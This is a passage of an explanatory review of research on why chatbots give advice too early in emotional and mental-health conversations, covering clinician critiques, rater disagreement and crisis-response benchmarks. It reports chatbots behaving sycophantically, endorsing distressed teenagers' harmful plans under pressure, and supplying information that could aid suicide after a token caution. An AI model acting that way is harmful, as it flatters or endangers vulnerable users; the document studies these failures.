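The models Laban tested date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers have since disagreed about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the models have the ability but misread what users mean, partly because the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption. Rewriting the users' messages to clarify their intentions recovered much of the lost performance. If that is right, a user might be able to correct the model by saying "no, that's not it",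 though a person in distress may not feel able to.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, found that models have a more basic difficulty in judging what information they lack. They built 5,251 problems in which they knew exactly which facts were missing, and tested models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the logic problems, the models almost never claimed to have everything they needed. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number missing more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right facts to ask for in more than 40% of these cases, and many stopped asking too soon.

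In the logic problems, an irrelevant first question did little harm if the model followed it with a relevant one. 12 of 14 models gathered enough information in these conversations almost as often as in those that began with a relevant question. Order mattered more in problems from clinical guidelines, where models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually learned every necessary fact. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next.

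These results suggest that chatbots answer early partly because they misjudge how much information they lack. A chatbot might ask the sleepless man one question, learn that he wakes at four, and treat that as enough to give advice. If so, rewarding questions more during training would only partly solve the problem, because the chatbot would also have to recognise when it needs more information.

Not every recent model answers early. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes models for unnecessary turns, and K2-Think V2 scored badly because it took too many turns, though it usually worked out what the user wanted. On factual questions, GPT-4.1 came close to the best balance between understanding the user and avoiding unnecessary turns. But it also gave Fonseca's simulated caregivers premature advice, so a model that clarifies factual questions well may not do as well with someone who has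 just had terrible news.

### Agreeing is different from solving

Sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, usually by agreeing with them, differs from the urge to solve, although people often blame it for everything chatbots do badly in emotional conversations. Suppose the woman who dreads Sundays writes, "I think I should stop visiting my mother." A sycophantic chatbot tells her that this sounds like a healthy boundary. A chatbot with the urge to solve may disagree and suggest that she limit the visit to two hours and have the shopping delivered. Both chatbots have answered her before finding out why she cries in the car.

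Preference optimisation can encourage both. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measures sycophancy as how far a user's stated opinion shifts a model's answer, and compares it at successive stages of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, instruction tuning left this shift unchanged and preference optimisation more than doubled it. In two smaller models, most of the increase came during instruction tuning. Researchers lack a similar before-and-after comparison for the timing of advice.

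Making a chatbot less sycophantic may do little to correct its other faults. Kumar and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to reduce its sycophancy. When replying to posts where the writer needed a challenge, the model gave one 20% of the time, up from 16%. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters its users less won't necessarily ask them more questions.

The two faults can also combine, as when a chatbot answers "Do I have ADHD?" with an immediate yes.

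### Other explanations for early advice

The simplest alternative explanation is that users ask for advice and chatbots give it. Many users do want advice, and most of the health users in KFF's poll said getting it quickly was a major attraction. But requests explain only some of the early advice. The person who was sad about leaving their friends hadn't asked for any, and GPT-3.5 still offered a reminder, while the human helper asked a question.

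The text that models first learn from could also be responsible, since people who post their problems online mostly get advice in return. In *ESC-Judge* (2025), telling models to follow Hill's three stages improved their replies at every stage, but least in the action stage, presumably because they already gave advice readily. Either the text or the later training could explain that readiness equally well. Shaikh's study provides some evidence that the text alone isn't responsible. A version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of its messages, close to the human rate, while the chat version asked them in 10.8%. But OpenAI has not published exactly how the two versions differ.

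Reply length is a more plausible explanation. A good question takes about ten words, so a 300-word reply to a three-sentence message has to be filled mostly with something else, such as advice. In the dementia study, Mistral wrote by far the longest replies and gave by far the most premature advice, while Baldo's models, limited to two sentences, mostly asked questions. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies were associated with worse results in five of six tasks, possibly because they contained more assumptions.

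However, length may be part of the training explanation rather than a rival to it. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* cites evidence that raters prefer longer replies, lists and bold text, and that preference optimisation therefore makes replies longer. A list of tips has all of these features. An experimenter could test the effect of length by limiting a model to 60 words, changing nothing else in the prompt, and counting how often it still gave advice first. Baldo's prompt changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of length.

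Commercial pressure may also favour quick answers. Companies want users to find a product useful within seconds. Laban and colleagues point out that developers usually test models on single, complete requests. A model that asks a question first gets no credit on such a test. It is reasonable to infer that these incentives encourage early advice, but no experiment has linked a company's product metrics to how soon its chatbot gives advice.

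Models might also be unable to identify what a person needs. Huang's results support this to some extent, but GPT-5.4 can conduct a long psychiatric interview when that is its task. Kumar and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify whether a person needed comfort, a challenge or practical help, using a model's internal activity just before it replied. The classifier was right 65.4% of the time, while the model's replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. The classifier may have relied largely on obvious cues in the wording, since a version given only the model's initial encoding of the words reached 59.9%. Even so, the information was available and the replies often failed to reflect it, so the problem looks more like a habitual way of responding than an inability to identify what people need.

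Preference training could just as easily teach a model to ask too many questions instead of advising early. Baldo and colleagues blamed assistant training for that habit, and they may be right about newer models if raters have come to like replies that end with a question. Because preference training could explain either habit, it predicts little until somebody examines which replies the raters chose. Researchers can do that for public collections such as UltraFeedback, but the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep most of their comparisons private.

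## What do clinicians find harmful in these replies?

Clinicians who object to early advice usually say that the chatbot misses information it needs, makes a decision that belongs to the client, leaves the client feeling dismissed, or sounds authoritative without having assessed anyone. The 17 therapists who commented on ChatGPT, Pi and Replika raised several of these objections, and some recur in later studies with other clinicians. None of these studies tracked outcomes for real clients, so "harmful" here means that a clinician predicted harm after reading or trying out a conversation.

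### Fifteen ethical risks

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed list of objections. It comes from the same project as *Therapy as an NLP Task*, which compared GPT-4 with peer counsellors. It adds 110 sessions in which the seven peer counsellors played the client, and 60 group meetings in which they discussed how the models behaved. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the same 27 simulated sessions as in the earlier paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

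The researchers sorted all the comments into 15 risks and matched them to professional codes of conduct, mainly that of the American Psychological Association.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Talking too much; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own problems |
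| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Handling crises badly; not recognising the limits of its competence; abandoning the client; relying on users to notice mistakes |

The list shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers didn't count. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, all of which are now old. The codes bind licensed professionals, so a chatbot that falls short of one hasn't broken a rule that applies to it.

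Several of the risks don't depend on timing. For example, the practitioners called "I understand" deceptive because a model has no self that could understand, and the phrase would be just as deceptive after an hour of careful questions. Most of the risks of early advice are in the first two groups.

### Advice for the wrong problem

In one of the 27 sessions, a client from the Global South had broken some rules at home. Her mother had found out, and the client was sad to see her hurt. The model replied that the client's worth did not depend on anyone else's actions or words. One psychologist objected that the reply had nothing to do with the client's culture, religion or values.

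The reply is kind, and it might suit someone whose partner had insulted her. But this client had said that her mother was hurt, not that she felt worthless. A counsellor might have asked what she wanted to happen between the two of them. The model instead treated low self-worth as the problem and offered comfort for it, so the client had to correct it or carry on talking about a problem she might not have.

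The psychologists also noticed that the model kept classifying different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a term from cognitive behavioural therapy for seeing things as either all good or all bad. One complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books". This objection applies even in more directive approaches such as cognitive behavioural therapy, because the therapist still needs to know which thought to work on.

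In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed replies from three recent models to 22 mental health experts. Several experts complained that the replies assumed what the client felt instead of asking. One said that the models were trying to validate the client's feelings but "might be really off". Agreeing with a wrong guess is easier than correcting it, so the conversation may continue on the basis of a feeling that nobody checked.

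Therapists guess at feelings too. The counsellor was guessing when she told the sleepless man that he had less company now, and she could have been wrong, but she then stopped and let him answer. The guess would have done more damage if she had immediately suggested three ways to make friends at work.

### Solutions the client had no part in

Iftikhar and colleagues list imposed solutions as a separate risk because clients lose the chance to work through a problem themselves, even when the advice is sound. One psychologist said the model "imposed solutions without asking for additional context". A peer counsellor thought this left clients less room to reflect or find their own solutions. In cognitive behavioural therapy, therapists usually use guided discovery instead, asking questions that help clients test a belief or work out a next step.

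Clinicians value this partly because a therapist has power over a client. Someone in distress may follow a suggestion because a therapist made it, without working out whether it fits. Iftikhar and colleagues connect the models' long, authoritative replies to the rule that psychologists must not exploit people over whom they have authority. The connection is weak, since a lecture doesn't exploit anyone. The worry about power is reasonable, though a user can ignore a chatbot or close the window more easily than a client can walk out on a therapist.

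The experts in the study by Lee and colleagues were not against plans. One said that with a client who was frustrated with the help so far, she would work out together what had and hadn't helped, and then "come up with a game plan". Like the chatbots' replies, her session would end in a kind of advice, but the client would have helped to write it.

The psychologists who disliked imposed solutions also criticised the model for agreeing too much with clients. One client felt that her father wished she had never been born, and the model called this "a very significant pain" and a heavy burden. All three psychologists thought this reply reinforced an unhealthy belief that a therapist would have helped her to question.

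A person-centred therapist might have read the same reply as an ordinary reflection, because the model presented the father's wish as something the client felt, not as a fact. The psychologists had read the whole session and thought the client was imagining things. But neither they nor the model knew how her father had behaved. Asking what he had said or done would have been safer than agreeing with her or challenging her.

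### Clients who feel dismissed

A rupture is a strain in the relationship between therapist and client. The client may confront the therapist, for example by complaining or rejecting a suggestion, or may withdraw by going quiet, changing the subject or agreeing just to avoid conflict. Ruptures are a normal part of therapy. Lee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) that links successful repair of ruptures to better outcomes and fewer clients dropping out. However, ruptures may also be easier to repair with clients who are already doing well.

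Early advice can cause a rupture that is hard to see. When the woman who dreads Sundays said "maybe next week", she might have been considering shorter visits or politely giving up on being understood. The chatbot treated her answer as agreement and continued planning.

To test how well models handle such moments, Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations between a chatbot and a user, each containing one or two ruptures. They adapted the conversations from the manual of a rating system that researchers use to find ruptures in therapy sessions. The 22 experts, who included psychologists, social workers, counsellors and five doctoral students, each read seven conversations. They named the type of rupture, explained how they would repair it, and rated a repair written by each model from 1 (not at all effective) to 5 (most effective).

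| | Correct broad category (%) | Correct exact type (%) | Average rating of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking | 100 | 90.5 | 2.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 95.2 | 3.14 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 100 | 100 | 2.95 |
| Experts | 73.4 | 55.8 | Not rated |

The models matched the researchers' labels far better than the experts did, yet their repairs averaged only 2.99. The models' instructions included the manual's definitions, and the conversations came from the same manual, so the closer match doesn't show that the models understand ruptures better than clinicians do. Experts who already knew the rating system well also did better, matching the broad category 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the others. Years of clinical experience made no detectable difference.

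Some of the labels are also questionable. In one conversation, the official label was defensiveness, but all seven experts who read it chose "minimal response", a form of withdrawal. The label may be wrong, or the conversation may be too short for anyone to tell. One expert raised the second possibility about another client, whose brief answers could be a sign of withdrawal or just the way that client talks.

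The experts most often complained that the models' repairs moved too quickly from acknowledging the problem to solving it. One expert said this leaves no chance to name what the user is experiencing. In another case, the client wanted to explain the background, but the model kept steering towards a twice-weekly plan. Experts also found many replies shallow, mechanical or scripted.

Some of these faults probably came from the instructions, which told the models to choose one of ten repair strategies and reply in a single sentence. That limit makes depth difficult, but it doesn't excuse the haste, because the models could still have asked a short question such as "What did I miss?"

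The experts' ratings support the complaint about haste less than their comments do. Gemini changed the task or goal in 11 of the 21 conversations. ChatGPT validated the client's reaction or invited the client to talk in 17, which is closer to what the experts said they wanted, but its repairs scored slightly lower than Gemini's. Either the wording mattered more than the strategy, or the experts objected to haste more in general than when they scored individual replies.

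A rating of 2.99 is also hard to interpret, because nobody rated repairs written by humans for comparison. The experts knew that an AI had written the replies, and eight of the 22 had a negative view of AI in counselling, while five had a positive one. Even so, some were pleasantly surprised, and one called the replies "better than expected for AI". Several said that none of the replies would have made the rupture worse, so an expert can think a reply moves too fast without thinking it dangerous.

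*Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Moylan and Doherty, 2025) reports similar complaints about two apps that are not general assistants. Replika is a companion app, and Wysa is a mental health app that offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and other approaches. In 2023, eight professionals, including trainee psychotherapists, assistant psychologists and crisis line volunteers, tried both apps while playing the kind of client they met at work.

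A social worker told Wysa that she was being abused, and it offered her a grounding exercise, which calms people by directing their attention to their surroundings. This can help someone who is panicking, but as a response to abuse it suggests that the problem is her agitation rather than the abuse. A social care worker who played a homeless client found that Wysa ignored the homelessness. Another participant told Wysa twice that she was struggling and got the same reply both times, so repeating a client's words can feel as dismissive as giving advice.

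The participants had less than two years' experience on average, and they were playing clients, so they could only guess how a real client would feel. But the comparison is useful because Wysa, according to Lee and colleagues, combined scripted cognitive behavioural content with free text from the user. A chatbot can therefore offer solutions first because its designers wrote it that way, without the preference training that researchers suspect is the cause in general-purpose chatbots. The participants did praise Wysa for declining to give a diagnosis and telling the user to seek one elsewhere.

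### Sounding like a clinician

A general-purpose chatbot can recommend a treatment just as fluently and confidently when it knows almost nothing about the user as when it knows a great deal. Clinicians worry that users will take this confidence as a sign that the chatbot has assessed them when it hasn't. Most users also don't have a peer counsellor's training. One counsellor who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues said that the model made quite a few mistakes but that she was "knowledgeable enough to redirect it".

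An explanation can also do harm if it comes too early. Another peer counsellor reported that the model had told them that their own actions were contributing to their mental health problems. Therapists say similar things, but the sleepless man's counsellor heard his story before telling him that his worrying could be keeping him awake. In a first reply, the same remark could easily have sounded like blame.

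In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how often professionals think a written answer oversteps in this way. They took 100 questions from Counsel Chat, the public forum that Wang and colleagues also used, and collected answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the forum's therapists. Five mental health professionals from a pool of 100 rated each answer, without knowing that AI had written any of them. Among other things, they judged whether the answer contained medical advice, meaning guidance on therapy or diagnosis that only a licensed professional should give.

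The professionals flagged 7% of GPT-4's answers on average, 8% of Gemini's and 14% of Llama's. They flagged the therapists' answers most often, at 17%, although the forum had verified that they were therapists. Like the models, the therapists had each read only one anonymous post, and being licensed gave them no more information about the person who wrote it. The flags therefore seem to reflect how little was known about that person at least as much as who wrote the answer.

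These counts may also reflect a rather strict standard. Some of the flagged passages suggested cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness, which the professionals said require tailoring and oversight. Many clinicians, however, would be glad to hear that someone had learned about mindfulness from a chatbot. GPT-4 also occasionally recommended types of antidepressant, which is more serious. Professionals who spent the most time on the task marked more sentences as medical advice, so more careful reading tends to produce a higher count.

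Li and colleagues then tried to provoke the faults. Ten professionals wrote 120 realistic questions, 20 for each of six faults, and five other practitioners checked nine models' answers. The table shows the percentage of answers with each of four faults for five of the models.

| Model | Unsupported assumptions | Speculation about symptoms | Suggesting a therapy technique | Recommending a medicine |
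|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 60 | 85 | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 | 37 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 | 25 | 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 10 |

The professionals designed each question to trigger the fault, so these are not the rates an ordinary user would see. Each figure is based on about 20 answers, so chance could explain most of the differences in the first column. But it can't plausibly explain why GPT-5 suggested therapy techniques so much more often than GPT-4, or why it recommended medicines in nearly half of its answers when most of the other models almost never did.

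Of the nine models, GPT-5 made the fewest unsupported assumptions but gave the most clinical advice. A newer model can improve on one of the clinicians' complaints while getting worse on another, and a single "safety" score would hide this.

Language models are poor at spotting these faults. Li and colleagues gave eight of them the definitions and an example of each fault, and the best achieved an F1 score of only 50% against the practitioners' labels. LLM judges also tended to rate the forum answers higher than the professionals did. This is another reason to be cautious about studies that rely on an LLM judge alone, such as the one with the dementia caregivers.

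### How far clinicians disagree

All this evidence depends on clinicians' judgement, and clinicians can disagree sharply about the same reply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented users with problems ranging from ADHD to psychosis. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of any potential harm.

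The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the replies rather than from differences between raters or error. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Across all ratings it was 0.269, so roughly 27% of the variation came from real differences between the replies.

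The raters agreed least on whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that both had understood the scale. Rater C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

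The psychiatrists also had different ideas of what a reply is for. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone and was lenient about the rest. Rater B thought empathy and practical next steps mattered most, because a safe but cold reply may lead the person to close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed culture, pointing out that a reply that works in one community might be completely wrong in another.

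The three raters might disagree about a sympathetic first reply that gives the sleepless man eight tips and suggests seeing a doctor. Rater A would probably pass it, since nothing in it is dangerous. Rater B might like the practical steps. Rater C would probably mark it down for not mentioning that it came from an AI and for assuming that the same tips suit everyone. The psychologists in Iftikhar's study would object that the chatbot hadn't asked him anything, but none of the three raters would necessarily raise this. The eight scales included one for practical next steps but none for whether the advice came too soon.

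Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a number that represents nobody's view. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 4 and another rates it 2, the average of 3 would suggest a mediocre reply, though neither psychiatrist judged it mediocre. They also doubt that longer discussion would help, because reaching agreement would require one psychiatrist to give up a defensible position.

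The psychiatrists did disagree, but by less than the intraclass correlations suggest. This coefficient falls when the replies are similar in quality, because there are few real differences for raters to agree about. All three psychiatrists gave average scores between 3.6 and 4.2, and a typical rating was about half a point from the panel's average. They disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm, where that distance was about 0.6, compared with 0.46 for ADHD.

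It is also unclear which rater saw the most harm. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but then treats Rater C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 on the two harm scales as signs of greater concern. If 5 was the best score, Rater C thought the replies were almost harmless, though not very good. The study had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States. Each rated every reply only once, so we don't know how closely their ratings would match if they repeated them a month later.

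### Where clinicians agree

Other panels have agreed much more closely. In *CounselBench*, agreement on overall quality, empathy and three other measures ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The panel rated both models' answers and therapists' forum posts. The posts scored much lower (an average of 2.60 for overall quality, against 4.29 for Llama's answers), so there were larger differences to agree about. Li and colleagues did not calculate this statistic for medical advice, the measure most relevant to early advice.

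Specific criteria also seem to help raters agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a structured set of questions agreed at about 0.77. Under these criteria, a chatbot that diagnoses a user can receive the worst rating, "high potential for harm". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the criteria for that study, but the raters were not clinical experts.

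High agreement among raters doesn't prove that the criteria are right. If the instructions say that diagnosing a user is potentially harmful, raters will agree that a reply containing a diagnosis is potentially harmful, whatever they would have thought without the instructions. In such a study, the people who wrote the criteria settled the disagreement before the rating began.

Claims about what a chatbot did are therefore more reliable than claims that it was harmful. Clinicians can check whether a reply suggested a breathing exercise before asking a question, and the five psychologists who labelled therapists' remarks for Baldo and colleagues agreed fairly well on that sort of judgement. Judging whether the exercise came too soon depends more on the clinician's school of therapy and on what the client wanted. Judging whether it was harmful also depends on the clinician's tolerance for risk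 and on a guess about a person the clinician has never met.

Several groups of clinicians, looking at different chatbots, have complained about advice that comes too fast. The complaint is therefore unlikely to be one therapist's quirk, though the groups may share some assumptions from their training. Jafari and colleagues suggest that researchers ask experts to state their clinical approach before they rate anything, and report the ratings separately for each approach. Readers could then see whether cognitive behavioural therapists object to early advice as much as person-centred therapists do, which they can't learn from any of these studies.

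## What is missed when the person may be in danger?

A man asks a chatbot how to sign his car over to his brother and find a new home for his dog. Most people who ask this are moving abroad or into a smaller flat and want a checklist. A few are putting their affairs in order because they intend to kill themselves, and clinicians learn to treat giving things away as a warning sign. Asking "What's changed for you?" might show which is true of this man, but a chatbot that goes straight to the paperwork doesn't find out.

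Practical questions can also hide mania and delusions. During the week when he slept three hours a night and felt marvellous, the man who now wakes at four might have asked how to borrow against his house to start a company. Someone who believes the neighbours can hear his thoughts might ask how to soundproof a bedroom. A chatbot can correct a wrong tip about sleep later in the conversation, but a person in danger may act on its answer before sending another message.

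OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Such rare conversations are hard to count. The first figure also excludes people who give only indirect signs, like the man with the dog.

### What a clinician asks

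A clinician who notices a sign like this carries out a risk assessment. She asks whether the person has wished to be dead, has thought about suicide, has a plan and the means to carry it out, and intends to act on it. She also asks about past attempts, alcohol and drug use, and who or what gives the person a reason to live. Research has not supported the common fear that such questions plant the idea of suicide.

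When a person may be in danger, the clinician asks blunter questions than "What are the nights like?" and is more directive. She may ask a relative to make the home safer, write a plan with the person for the next few hours, or arrange a hospital admission. Her usual reasons for holding back no longer apply. A client can complain the next week about a poor suggestion on coffee, but a suicide can't be undone, and someone in a manic or psychotic episode may not see that anything is wrong. She still asks questions before acting, because "I can't go on like this" may call for an ambulance or for another half hour of listening.

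### Ten guidelines and ten messages

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten guidelines and manuals that major US and UK health bodies publish or recommend to therapists, and identifies 17 features of good care. Nine of the ten documents include client-centred care, such as shared decisions, and seven also include redirecting clients when necessary, for example by challenging their thinking. Eight include warnings against enabling suicidal thoughts. The manuals mostly come from cognitive behavioural therapy, and person-centred texts might have put less weight on challenging clients.

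The researchers then tested GPT-4o and four of Meta's Llama models for stigma. The models read 72 short descriptions of people with depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or only everyday troubles, and answered questions such as whether they would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, but neither did so for people with only everyday troubles.

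GPT-4o showed about as much stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia as the American public did in 2018, and less towards depression. A chatbot has no colleagues, and its survey answers may not predict how it treats users. The result still matters for diagnosis because stigma can lead clinicians to blame physical complaints on mental illness. A chatbot with the same bias might stop asking about physical symptoms once it has named a mental disorder.

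The second experiment is closer to a real conversation. A psychiatrist on the team wrote two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. Each message had a yes-or-no test of whether the reply was appropriate. The models had a system prompt that summarised the guidelines, and in some runs they also read part of a real therapy transcript first. GPT-4o marked the replies, and its marks almost always matched those of two team members.

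Every model replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for 16 licensed therapists. The models replied appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model managed only about 45% on delusions. Five publicly available chatbots used for therapy or support did worse overall, at around 50%, though each gave only ten replies.

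One of the suicidal messages mentioned a recent loss and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone die by suicide. GPT-4o sympathised, suggested seeing a mental health professional and then supplied the information. A rater who checked only for empathy and a referral would have passed that reply.

In one of the messages about delusions, the client was convinced that they had died. Every model invited the client to say more, but none said that the client was alive, so they all failed. Failing them for this is debatable, since therapists who treat psychosis often explore a belief before they question it. But the replies do show that a question can be the wrong response if it takes the delusion for granted. One of the commercial chatbots did this by sympathising with the client over the death.

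The comparison with therapists rests on few replies. Each therapist saw only half of the ten messages, so their 93% pass rate means about six of 80 replies failed. One researcher marked every reply. Two messages per symptom can't represent everything a person with delusions might say. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The system prompt greatly improved their scores, so people who used them without one probably got worse replies.

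### Explicit statements and indirect questions

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a much wider range of messages, 2,046 in all, from public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and invented conversations. Each model replied to every message three times, without a system prompt. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and people with experience of mental illness helped write. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 1.

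| Model | All messages | Messages about self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.26 | 1.2 or less |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 2.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51 | 1.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79 | 17.51 |

The first column looks reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. About one in six of Grok 4 Fast's replies to messages about self-harm were harmful. The model often gave a brief caution and then provided what the user had asked for. GPT-5 nano was at least 14 times less likely to give a harmful reply to the same messages.

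The judge was GPT-4o mini, one of the five models tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, which received the lowest average score. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two humans were within one point of each other 95% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

All five models were fairly reliable when a user stated a crisis outright. They did worse when the user asked for information without saying why, and often gave a neutral, accurate answer without asking the reason. Yet models could label such messages as signs of a crisis when that was their task. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap between labeling messages and answering them in ordinary requests for advice.

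Experts can't always tell from one message whether someone is in crisis either. When one of the study's four experts classed a message as an anxiety crisis, another classed the same message as no crisis about half the time. The experts had only the text, whereas a chatbot can ask the person follow-up questions.

### Teenagers who want a yes

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked ten chatbots to support two bad ideas. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini, companion apps and therapy apps. Clark reports that they endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases, although the counts for the individual chatbots add up to 20. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one of the six ideas, and one companion app endorsed five.

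Nine of the ten chatbots supported a depressed 15-year-old girl's plan to stay in her room for a month and talk to no human being, although all ten opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine. When the girl used a euphemism for suicide, three supported her, apparently without understanding what she meant. The chatbots responded at once when suicide was mentioned explicitly. Asking the girl what she meant might have been enough to reveal the danger.

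Asking more questions would not have prevented every failure. The chatbots had been told that a 16-year-old boy with bipolar disorder had stopped his medication, was barely sleeping and believed that God had commanded him to begin a street mission. Four of them still supported his plan to leave school for the mission, which is closer to sycophancy than to premature advice.

Clark praised the chatbots and pressed them to take a clear position. Some objected at first but then agreed. The pilot therefore shows what chatbots could agree to when a teenager persists, but not what they would suggest unprompted. One person ran all the conversations, and the pilot did not test human therapists with the same requests.

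In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, two chatbots also gave advice without asking for context. They answered invented adolescents' questions about eating, weight and appearance with lists of things to do, though they discouraged drastic measures when a persona kept asking how to lose weight quickly. A list of healthy meals suits a teenager who eats too many crisps better than one who has secretly stopped eating lunch, and without asking, the chatbots could not distinguish them.

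### What newer models do better

Developers have put a lot of work into this. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians. By OpenAI's own scoring, the new version met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. In conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from the new version than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

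Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, reports harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm. Long conversations are much harder. The table shows the percentage of simulated conversations on these subjects in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, first without a system prompt and then with the one Anthropic uses on its own website.

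| Model | No system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60 | 94 |

The margins of error, which reach 14 points, are too wide to rank the models, but the gap between the columns is too large to be chance. A company that builds its own product on Claude doesn't automatically get the website's prompt, so its users may get results closer to the first column unless the company adds its own safeguards.

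It is harder to say whether Claude has improved over time. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, from late 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 behaved appropriately in 86% of long conversations without a system prompt, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since updated its tests, so Fable 5.1's score of 60% doesn't prove a decline. In June 2026, however, Anthropic reported some regressions on suicide and self-harm, which it largely corrected through the system prompt.

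Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish these from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. They also found that it sometimes agreed that self-harm brings relief, even while discouraging it. In their tests of other kinds of risky request, it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended.

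Newer releases may be better still. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger lies in the context rather than in an explicit request, and that it makes fewer unnecessary refusals. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found older models weak at handling this kind of danger, though the reported improvement covers every kind of risk, not just mental health. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

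These are the companies' own tests, and each company decides what counts as a good reply. The conversations are also deliberately difficult, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary users in crisis get a bad answer. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found some of the same strengths when it tested Claude with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Claude offered crisis resources when testers hinted at self-harm and didn't drop the subject when they tried to change it. But the nonprofit also found that Claude often misjudged whether a teenager needed information, a listener or a referral.

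### When the hotline number comes too soon

Suppose the woman who dreads Sundays writes, "I can't do this any more." She may mean the visits to her mother, or she may mean her life. If the chatbot says it is sorry, gives her a hotline number and stops there, it has made a premature referral, sending her elsewhere before finding out what she meant. It has guessed too early, as it did when it suggested shorter visits. She may decide that she said something alarming and choose her words more carefully next time.

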